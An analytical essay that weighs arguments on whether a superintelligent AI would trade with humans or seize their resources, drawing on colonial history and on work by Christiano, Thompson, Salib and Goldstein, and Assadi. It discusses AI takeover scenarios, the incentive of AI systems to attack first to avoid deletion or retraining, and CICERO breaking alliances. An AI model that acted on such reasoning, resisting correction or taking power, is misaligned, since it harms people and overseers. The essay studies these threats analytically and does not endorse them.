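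In 2025, Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, defended the relevance of comparative advantage with a simple web tool that divides work between ten humans and ten AIs. Even when the AIs are better at everything, the tool assigns the humans work that increases total output. Critics objected that AI companies would keep adding copies of their AIs until the last one earned barely more than it cost to run.

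Krier was discussing jobs in an economy with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He did not claim that trade would restrain a superintelligence able to seize the Earth, and he agreed that comparative advantage would not be enough to make people flourish. His later discussion with Charles Dillon, described in *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, was also about the labour market. Dillon thinks comparative advantage matters little once AI is capable and cheap enough, but he calls this a thought experiment about an extreme case. Both could be right, because people could still have useful work that does not pay a living wage.

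### Why we don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) replies that we don't because we can't talk to them. Ants could clean the inside of pipes, find gas leaks or chase other insects off crops, and we can't get most of these services by force. By her estimate, a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. They could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, compared with around $35 an hour for a human cleaner in the United States.

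Even a very short message would help. If we could tell ants to leave the kitchen or die, and give them a plate of honey in the garden for leaving, both sides would gain. Others have made a similar point about mosquitoes, which might agree to stop biting people in exchange for stored animal blood if we could negotiate with them. Feeding them might well be cheaper than exterminating them. An AI could certainly talk to us, so it would not face the obstacle that keeps us from trading with insects.

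Grace is right that weakness alone does not make trade pointless. Her examples all involve something the stronger side cannot easily do for itself, as the Hudson's Bay Company could not easily trap its own beaver. We cannot build a machine as small and cheap as an ant, but a superintelligence might build a machine that does everything a human does. Grace accepts that at some point we will be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us. She argues only that AIs may become powerful before then, so we could fill useful niches for a while.

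Communication also lets the stronger side make threats and false promises. Robinson used promises to remove the last free Tasmanians from their country after force had failed. A person who moves because an AI warned her still loses her home, though she is better off than an ant that gets no warning.

### What it would cost to take the Earth

Colonial governments often kept buying from people because fighting them was expensive. Armstrong thinks an AI would try force even with a tiny chance of success. In his example, you can make a hundred cat videos a day and the world will end tonight. He writes that the AI would try to seize your energy even if its chance of success were one in fifty thousand.

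The threshold appears to be higher on his own numbers. The day's trade saves the AI 1,000 joules, while taking your energy for the day would gain it a million. If a failed attempt ended the trade, the AI would need a one-in-a-thousand chance of success to break even. That is still a low threshold, but neither figure includes what people might do to an AI that attacked them and lost. Suppose the AI already has 10 million joules a day of its own and humans would switch it off if it failed. It would then need about a 91% chance of success, because it would be risking 10 million joules to gain one million.

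An AI that controlled the rest of the Sun's output would have to be even more certain of winning before it attacked the Earth. If it would lose everything in a failed attack, the extra light would be worth the risk only if the chance of failure were below about one in two billion. So even an AI that is almost certain to win may do better to forgo a very small gain. This protects us only if people could still seriously harm such an AI, which is hard to believe once it has surrounded the Sun.

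Leaving people alone also carries risks for an AI. Soares argues that humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. A powerful AI could remove this danger by killing everyone, but it could also keep watch on us instead. In the discussion under the essay, Carl Shulman writes that guarding each human with several superintelligent police would take little energy compared with what our bodies already use. If he is right, an AI would not need to kill us to be safe. We would be "politically dead", like the Herero in Leutwein's plan, but unlike them we would not be useful as workers.

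Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in the same discussion that weaker AIs may be more dangerous in this respect. An AI unsure of winning might kill most people because that was the easiest way to win, or might threaten to kill people and then carry out the threat. Conflict between AIs could have the same result. If several were racing to expand, one that stopped to protect people might lose a large share of the available resources to a rival that was a few days faster. Christiano considers this the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover. European powers in Africa were also quicker to annex land when they feared a rival would take it first.

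He also thinks pollution is more likely to kill people than a shell around the Sun. An AI that built factories as fast as it could would ruin the climate and kill a great many people, even if it never attacked anyone. Settlers east of the Mississippi helped drive Indians off their land, partly by destroying the game they lived on.

### How much it would take to spare us

An AI might give up very little by avoiding this. Christiano guesses that it could keep the Earth livable by expanding about a month more slowly, and that killing us would add between a billionth and a trillionth to the resources it could eventually use. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also puts the likely delay at less than a month and the lost resources at well under a billionth. The AI would lose even less if it let the oceans boil and kept people in shelters. These figures are guesses about technology that does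 not exist, but the losses are much smaller than what Georgia's planters would have given up by leaving the Cherokees on their cotton land.

If sparing us takes so few resources, an AI that cared only slightly about humans might do it even if we had nothing to sell. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people spend far more than that on the environment, on animals and on gods whose existence they doubt. He thinks an AI's preferences are likely to be a similarly messy mix, which could easily include some concern for the people who created it. Horses are a small example of a species that benefits from another's preferences. Their numbers in the United States have recovered to more than 6 million since 1960, largely because people enjoy riding them.

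Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI would have to care about us in exactly the right way. An AI with a slight wish to preserve humans might change us first, as people might remove painful parasites from nature if they could. An AI that wanted to grant our wishes might do so until somebody wished for everyone to die. Or it might count every living thing as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals.

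These examples give more reason to doubt that the future will be good than to doubt that humans will survive. In several of them, people go on living but are confined to one small world or stuck with the values of the 2020s. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as dying. Soares thinks an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but he would say it had killed us if it replaced us with an improved imitation. Christiano believes an AI takeover has about an even chance of causing billions of deaths.

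A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raises a simpler objection. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends his whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. If sparing the Earth means giving up one galaxy out of a billion, the AI loses a hundred billion stars, and an AI with a slight preference for humans may have a better use for them. In the inequality, $S$ must outweigh $N$, and $N$ can be enormous even when it is a billionth of the AI's wealth.

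The author answers that slight concern means being willing to give up a billionth of everything, not having a preference so weak that a galaxy outweighs it. This clarifies the phrase but leaves open whether an AI would have this kind of concern. People often have it, partly because an extra dollar matters less to them as they get richer. An AI that valued its billionth galaxy as much as its first would have to care about us a great deal to give one up.

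The *Notes* put the chance of such slight concern at about 85%, with a 20% chance that it would not be enough, perhaps because the AI was impatient or racing against others. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill people, they estimate that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average and everyone in about one case in four. These estimates are one person's rough judgement, but someone who shares them can accept most of Yudkowsky's argument about trade and still think extinction is less likely than not.

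### How far the colonial comparison holds

| | Colonists | A superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Used local people, or brought families, convicts and slaves | Might copy itself or build machines |
| Food and local knowledge | Often relied on local people at first | Needs no food, and could learn much of what people know from their records |
| Surroundings | Needed air, water and soil, as local people did | Might do without a livable planet |
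| Other places to expand | Usually had people living there already | Most of the solar system is empty |
| Starting point | Had a home country overseas | Would start on computers that people built and supply with power |
| Concern for the weaker side | Some, which settlers often overrode | Unknown |

An AI that could copy its own workers would have even less need for trade than the settlers did. Settlers took decades to arrive in large numbers, and until then they had reason to buy food and furs from the people already there. A company or an AI can copy a program in minutes, though each copy still needs chips and electricity. Humans would lose almost all of the protection that Bengali weavers and Congolese rubber collectors got from being hard to replace.

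The AI case is also worse because AIs and humans need different surroundings. However much land they took, colonists wanted a country where humans could live, and survivors could move to the parts that nobody else wanted. An AI that changed the air or blocked the sunlight would leave no such places.

However, Armstrong notes that much of what a country could gain by invading another today is in the other country's people and infrastructure, which war would damage. An AI would at first be in a similar position, because it would depend on human technicians, power stations and chip factories. It would also start out surrounded by people who could switch it off, whereas a colonial power that lost a battle overseas could usually send another army.

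This dependence would give an AI good reason to cooperate with people at first, just as the first settlers at Auckland had good reason to buy Māori potatoes. The dependence would weaken as the AI built its own robots and factories. People could therefore infer little from its early good behaviour about what it would do later, unless they had some other way to find out what it wanted.

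## Proposed reasons a powerful AI would still trade

An AI that no longer depended on people might still have selfish reasons to deal with them peacefully. Most of the reasons economists and legal scholars have proposed resemble arrangements colonial powers made with weaker peoples, so the colonial record is a fair test of how long such arrangements last.

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. He first assumes that humans can still punish the AI, then weakens their position step by step.

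### Punishing a thief

The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, humans can let the theft go, or they can take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity. The AI does best if it steals and gets away with it, but it would rather buy than steal and be punished. Humans will punish a theft only if they lose less by punishing it than they lost from the theft. If they lose 30 from a theft and would lose 20 by punishing it, they punish, so the AI buys its zinc. If they lose only 10 from a theft, they let it go, so the AI steals.

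Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because preventing all of it would be too expensive. But an AI could steal 10 repeatedly. To stop it, humans would have to punish a small theft at a loss to discourage the next one.

A powerful AI might still trade if others could punish it for taking what it wanted. The East India Company was once in this position. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb to get better trading terms, and lost. It had to ask for a pardon and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees before he let it trade again. For more than sixty years afterwards, it mostly bought what it wanted in Bengal. The Company still wanted profit when it conquered Bengal in 1757, but by then the empire was too weak to punish it.

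### Taxing people instead of trading with them

Thompson argues that even if humans could neither punish a powerful AI nor escape from it, the AI wouldn't take everything, because people who lose everything have little reason to go on producing. Olson gave the same reason in his account of the stationary bandit.

Let S be what the AI gets in the first year if it seizes all it can. Let s be the smaller amount it can seize in each later year, after people have cut back their work. Let T be a yearly tax that leaves people enough to keep producing. The AI's patience is δ, the value it puts today on receiving 1 next year.

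A tax that continues forever is worth T/(1 − δ) today. Plunder is worth S now plus the later takings, so the AI does at least as well by taxing when

$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

$$\delta(S-s) \ge S-T$$

The right side is the extra gain from plunder in the first year, and the left side is the drop in takings after that, discounted by one year.

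If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, then 90δ must be at least 60, so δ must be at least two thirds. This corresponds to a discount rate of 50% a year, so even a rather impatient AI would meet the condition. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be much more patient, because it could keep backup copies of itself and need never die.

The AI in this model never trades. Thompson assumes that buying zinc would bring it less each year than even the reduced plunder, s, so it does better by taxing than by trading, no matter how patient it is. He calls taxation a kind of theft and describes the AI as a rational autocrat. The model therefore supports the claim that the AI would keep people alive and working, but not that it would pay them.

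The same formula applies when humans can flee to an AI's rivals. Then s is what remains to steal after some people have moved their production elsewhere, and T is the most the AI can steal without driving them away. Something like this happened in Bengal after the famine of 1770, when landlords lowered their rents to attract scarce tenants. The tenants had leverage because they could take their labour with them, whereas the Cherokees could not take their land to Oklahoma, and Georgia wanted them to leave. Rivals can also make things worse, as they did for the nutmeg growers of Banda.

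Thompson adds that an AI might bind itself to a fixed tax so that people would produce more. Lord Cornwallis did this in Bengal in 1793, when he fixed the land tax permanently to encourage landowners to bring waste land back into use. The British largely kept the bargain for as long as they ruled, which is good evidence that strong rulers can keep a promise when doing so is in their interest. However, they made the promise to the landlords, who for decades could still raise the rents of the people who farmed the land.

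### How patience can hurt

In Thompson's model, everything the AI collects comes from human work. He justifies this in a footnote by comparative advantage, since the AI's computing power might be more useful for something like interstellar engineering. So he assumes that humans remain the producers and gives the AI no option to replace them.

Suppose the AI could clear the people off their land for a single payment of 100 and then make 60 a year from the land without them. The other numbers stay the same.

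| Patience (δ) | Value of taxing | Value of plunder | Value of removing the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 133 | 123 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 500 |

An impatient AI plunders, a moderately patient one taxes, and a very patient one removes the people. Taxing is the best choice only when the discount factor δ is between two thirds and four fifths. If a superintelligence is as patient as Thompson expects, its δ is well above that range. By the same arithmetic, patient newcomers had more reason to seize land than impatient ones did.

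A patient AI would again have reason to leave people on the land if the land were worth less without them. If it could make only 35 a year from the land alone, it would gain more by taxing the people than by removing them, however patient it was. Bengal's weavers were in this position, but Tasmania's hunters were not.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that humans can neither punish nor escape. Once removal is possible, a far-sighted AI may be just as dangerous.

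### Refusing to produce

Thompson's last case is an AI with only one chance to take anything, so it has no interest in people's future output. He argues that humans could protect themselves by producing only enough to live on. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it may offer to pay people in advance to mine it.

Whether the AI pays in advance for zinc depends on what else it could do with its time. Let E be its gain from the trade, I its gain from leaving people alone and looking elsewhere, and β the value today of one unit of gain received when the zinc arrives. The AI pays in advance if βE is at least I. If E is 30 and I is 20, for example, β must be at least two thirds for it to pay in advance. Thompson adapted this model from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

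Thompson presents each of his cases as worse for humanity than the one before. Yet by his own numbers, humans do better against this AI than against the one that taxes them, because they receive the full price for their zinc. They can get that price because Thompson lets them refuse to work and gives this AI no way to make them, whereas he gives them no way to respond to the taxing AI.

The companies that wanted Congo rubber faced much the same problem, since they could steal very little until the villagers had collected it from the forest. They took hostages to force the villagers to collect it, rather than paying them in advance.

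Thompson argues in his conclusion that a patient AI would give its slaves food, health care and even education if this made them more productive. But an owner's interest in a slave's health also depends on how much a replacement costs. On Banda, the planters bought more slaves to replace those who died. An AI that could build a machine for less than it costs to keep a person healthy would have even less reason to provide health care.

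He also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them by accident, for example through pollution, and suggests that people might pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they could pay it with, since the AI would have to want something that it could not more easily make or take for itself.

### Contracts with AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes changing the law while humans are still strong enough for the change to matter. At present, an AI system is the property of the company that made it, which may delete or retrain the system if its goals differ from the company's. A capable system with different goals therefore has a reason to attack first, and people who foresee this have a reason to attack even sooner.

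They represent the conflict with the following payoffs, listing the AIs' payoff first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

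A treaty not to attack would not solve the problem, because no court could punish a side that broke it and won the war. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a law against deleting AIs would be enough. Such a law would burden humans and give them little in return, so AIs would expect them to repeal it.

They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages it, as corporations already can. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked, and a court could enforce a bargain of this size. In their example, each side gains 3 from each exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges both have more than the 5,000 that a surprise attack would bring.

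This total leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would in general only increase the number of exchanges needed. That is true only for very patient parties. If a party values each exchange at δ times the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. The discount rate could be as high as about 24% a year with one exchange a day, but no higher than 0.06% with one exchange a year. Frequent trade would meet this condition, and Salib and Goldstein have billions of contracts in mind.

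A bigger difficulty is that the attacker in the model collects 5,000 only once, whereas an AI that seized power stations would have their electricity every year. If the stolen property also brought in 4 in the time each exchange would take, trading could never catch up, because the attacker would start 5,000 ahead and move further ahead with every exchange.

Even if trade is worth more than an attack, the two sides may fight. An AI that expects humans to attack will expect to gain 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If a lasting peace is worth 6,000 to it, it should keep the peace only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that humans will do the same. If peace is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Contracts therefore reduce the danger most when both sides expect a great deal of trade.

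Humans would also need a reason to trust the AIs. Salib and Goldstein mention CICERO, an AI system from Meta that played the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average human, partly by persuading people to form alliances with it and then breaking them. But Diplomacy rewards betrayal and has no courts, so this is weak evidence about how an AI would behave if it could lose a lawsuit.

### What an AI would pay people to do

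Contracts are useful only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It is better than people at both mathematics and repairing computers, but it finds fewer primes whenever it uses its computers to steer a repair robot. It may therefore prefer to have people look after its machines in exchange for something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine. There are infinitely many primes, so it would always have a better use for its computers than repair work.

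Salib and Goldstein accept that this works only while the AI is short of something humans do not need, such as advanced computer chips, a limit Noah Smith's argument shares. If energy were the scarce resource, the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They add that an AI might buy land or materials from people who had no useful labour to sell, but concede that this would protect the sellers only until the AI had bought what it wanted.

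Salib and Goldstein's argument mainly concerns AIs of roughly human ability, which would risk a lot by fighting. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity might have nothing to gain from a contract. They would therefore not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities private. Sudden growth in the AIs' abilities or numbers could change the payoffs and make attack worthwhile again. In New Zealand, Māori had found the first settlers good customers, but the growth of the settler population changed the payoffs in this way.

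Some who argue that a powerful AI would still trade cite research on trade and peace among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have had less religious violence. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most international relations studies of the question also find that countries that trade more fight less.

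The Israeli experiment is the most relevant finding because it tested the attitudes of people on the stronger side. The other findings mostly concern groups under one government, or countries that could hurt each other in a war. They are good evidence that trade discourages fighting between such parties, but weaker evidence that it would restrain a party that could win with few losses.

The East India Company is a less encouraging example. As a corporation, it had the same rights that Salib and Goldstein would give to AIs. In 1717 a Mughal emperor also freed it from customs duties in Bengal in return for 3,000 rupees a year. These rights led to decades of profitable trade, and the Company had surely made far more than 1,667 bargains there by 1757. But the customs exemption also caused some of the hostility that led to the war, because the Company's employees used it for their private trade,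 which deprived Bengal's ruler of revenue.

### Fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi imagines a future in which AIs do all the useful work and people live off their land and shares, so his proposal does not depend on anyone wanting human labour. He argues that if the AIs also owned property, they would leave human property alone, because each would fear losing its own next. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

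Assadi compares humans in this future to the people of Alaska, who own property worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody else would feel their own property was safe afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. He points to Russia after the revolution, when the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. In the AXRP interview, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

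Russia was also in a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objects that robbing people who produce nothing would be different, because production would continue without them. He argues that AIs could draw an obvious line between owners who still do something useful and owners who do not.

Assadi replies that AIs would not stay useful forever. An AI that does useful work today can expect a better one to replace it. Like humans, it will then live on its savings, so it has a reason to oppose a rule that lets others rob anyone who isn't useful.

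Filan then imagines a group of AIs that will never become obsolete and already do 60% of the work, so they need not fear for their own savings. Assadi thinks they would still worry about the weaker AIs that do the other 40%, which might refuse to work or demand more pay after seeing what happened to the humans. Filan answers that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first, which is easier than destroying land. This would make seizing them less attractive, though Filan expects the owners of very valuable computers to learn to protect them better too.

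Filan also asks why people don't set a good example for future AIs by sparing pigs. Assadi answers that pigs do not respect anyone else's right to life, and that most people have never thought about the connection, whereas AIs would know that stronger AIs were coming. But Filan has the impression that most people who work on AI risk eat meat, and they have thought about stronger AIs. If fear of setting a bad example has so little effect on them, it may not restrain AIs much either.

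### When Assadi expects it to work

Assadi's argument depends on there being many AIs with different abilities. A single AI that overtook everyone else within days would have no partners to frighten by robbing humans. The argument also largely fails for a group that could coordinate perfectly, because its members could agree to rob humans and leave one another alone. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly. They would still have secrets and find it hard to guarantee their promises, problems that Fearon thought could lead rational governments into war.

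The change also has to be gradual. Assadi expects AIs to spend years working alongside people because they will be very good at some tasks and poor at others. During those years they would buy, sell and save under human law, and they would depend on that law themselves by the time they no longer needed people. In an essay he last edited in January 2026, he puts the chance of a sudden explosion in AI ability, driven by software improving itself, at 5 to 10%. In the AXRP interview, he guesses that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction is about 5 to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not.

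Having many AIs also creates a danger. Filan suggests that each might have a 0.5% chance of trying to seize human property, and that one success could set off others. If 200 AIs decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 63%. Assadi hopes that the others would stop it to protect the system they all rely on. He thinks the United States should have stopped settlers from invading Cherokee land for the same reason, but it did not.

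### Whose property colonists respected

Colonial powers often respected one another's claims while ignoring the claims of the people who lived on the land. The United States paid France for Louisiana, and Canada paid the Hudson's Bay Company for Rupert's Land, before making treaties with most of the peoples living there. At a conference in Berlin in 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming the African coast without inviting the African rulers of that land.

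Europeans took colonies from each other, but the winners often let the losing side's settlers keep their farms. When the French in Canada surrendered in 1760, the British let the French inhabitants keep their property.

American courts protected settlers' titles to land that Indians still occupied. In 1795 Georgia sold some 35 million acres, most of it Indian land, to companies that had bribed the legislators. The next legislature cancelled the sale, but in 1810 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not take the land back from people who had since bought it in good faith. Investors could therefore trust an American title even if it originated in bribery and Indians still lived on the land. Indian removal in the 1830s did not deter investors either, and some in New York and abroad helped finance it.

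Assadi might reply that most of these peoples never shared a legal system with the colonists. Māori did, at least on paper, because the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 promised them undisturbed possession of their land and the rights of British subjects. Yet in 1863 the colonial parliament passed a law that let the government confiscate land in districts it considered rebellious. Māori who had not fought lost land too, and the settlers did not conclude that their own farms were in danger.

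Land titles under the colonists' law helped many Indians in Michigan, where settlers had less use for the land, but did not protect the Creek families whom speculators cheated.

Colonists could feel safe because everyone knew whose land was at risk. Assadi doubts that humans and AIs would divide so clearly and expects many groups to include both. He also warns that denying AIs all rights would sharpen the division, as slavery did in Haiti, where the country's first ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804. This is a sensible reason not to treat capable AIs as slaves. But an AI could tell a human from a machine at least as easily as a settler could tell who was Cherokee, and it would know which group it belonged to.

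Many of the poorest settlers wanted the Cherokees' land, though if Assadi were right about who would object, they should have defended the Cherokees, since they had the most to fear from powerful neighbours. In 1832 Georgia divided the land into lots and gave them to white citizens in a lottery, so even a poor man had a chance of winning a farm. The strongest AIs could likewise offer weaker ones a share of human property, and a weaker AI might accept it even if it expected to become obsolete.
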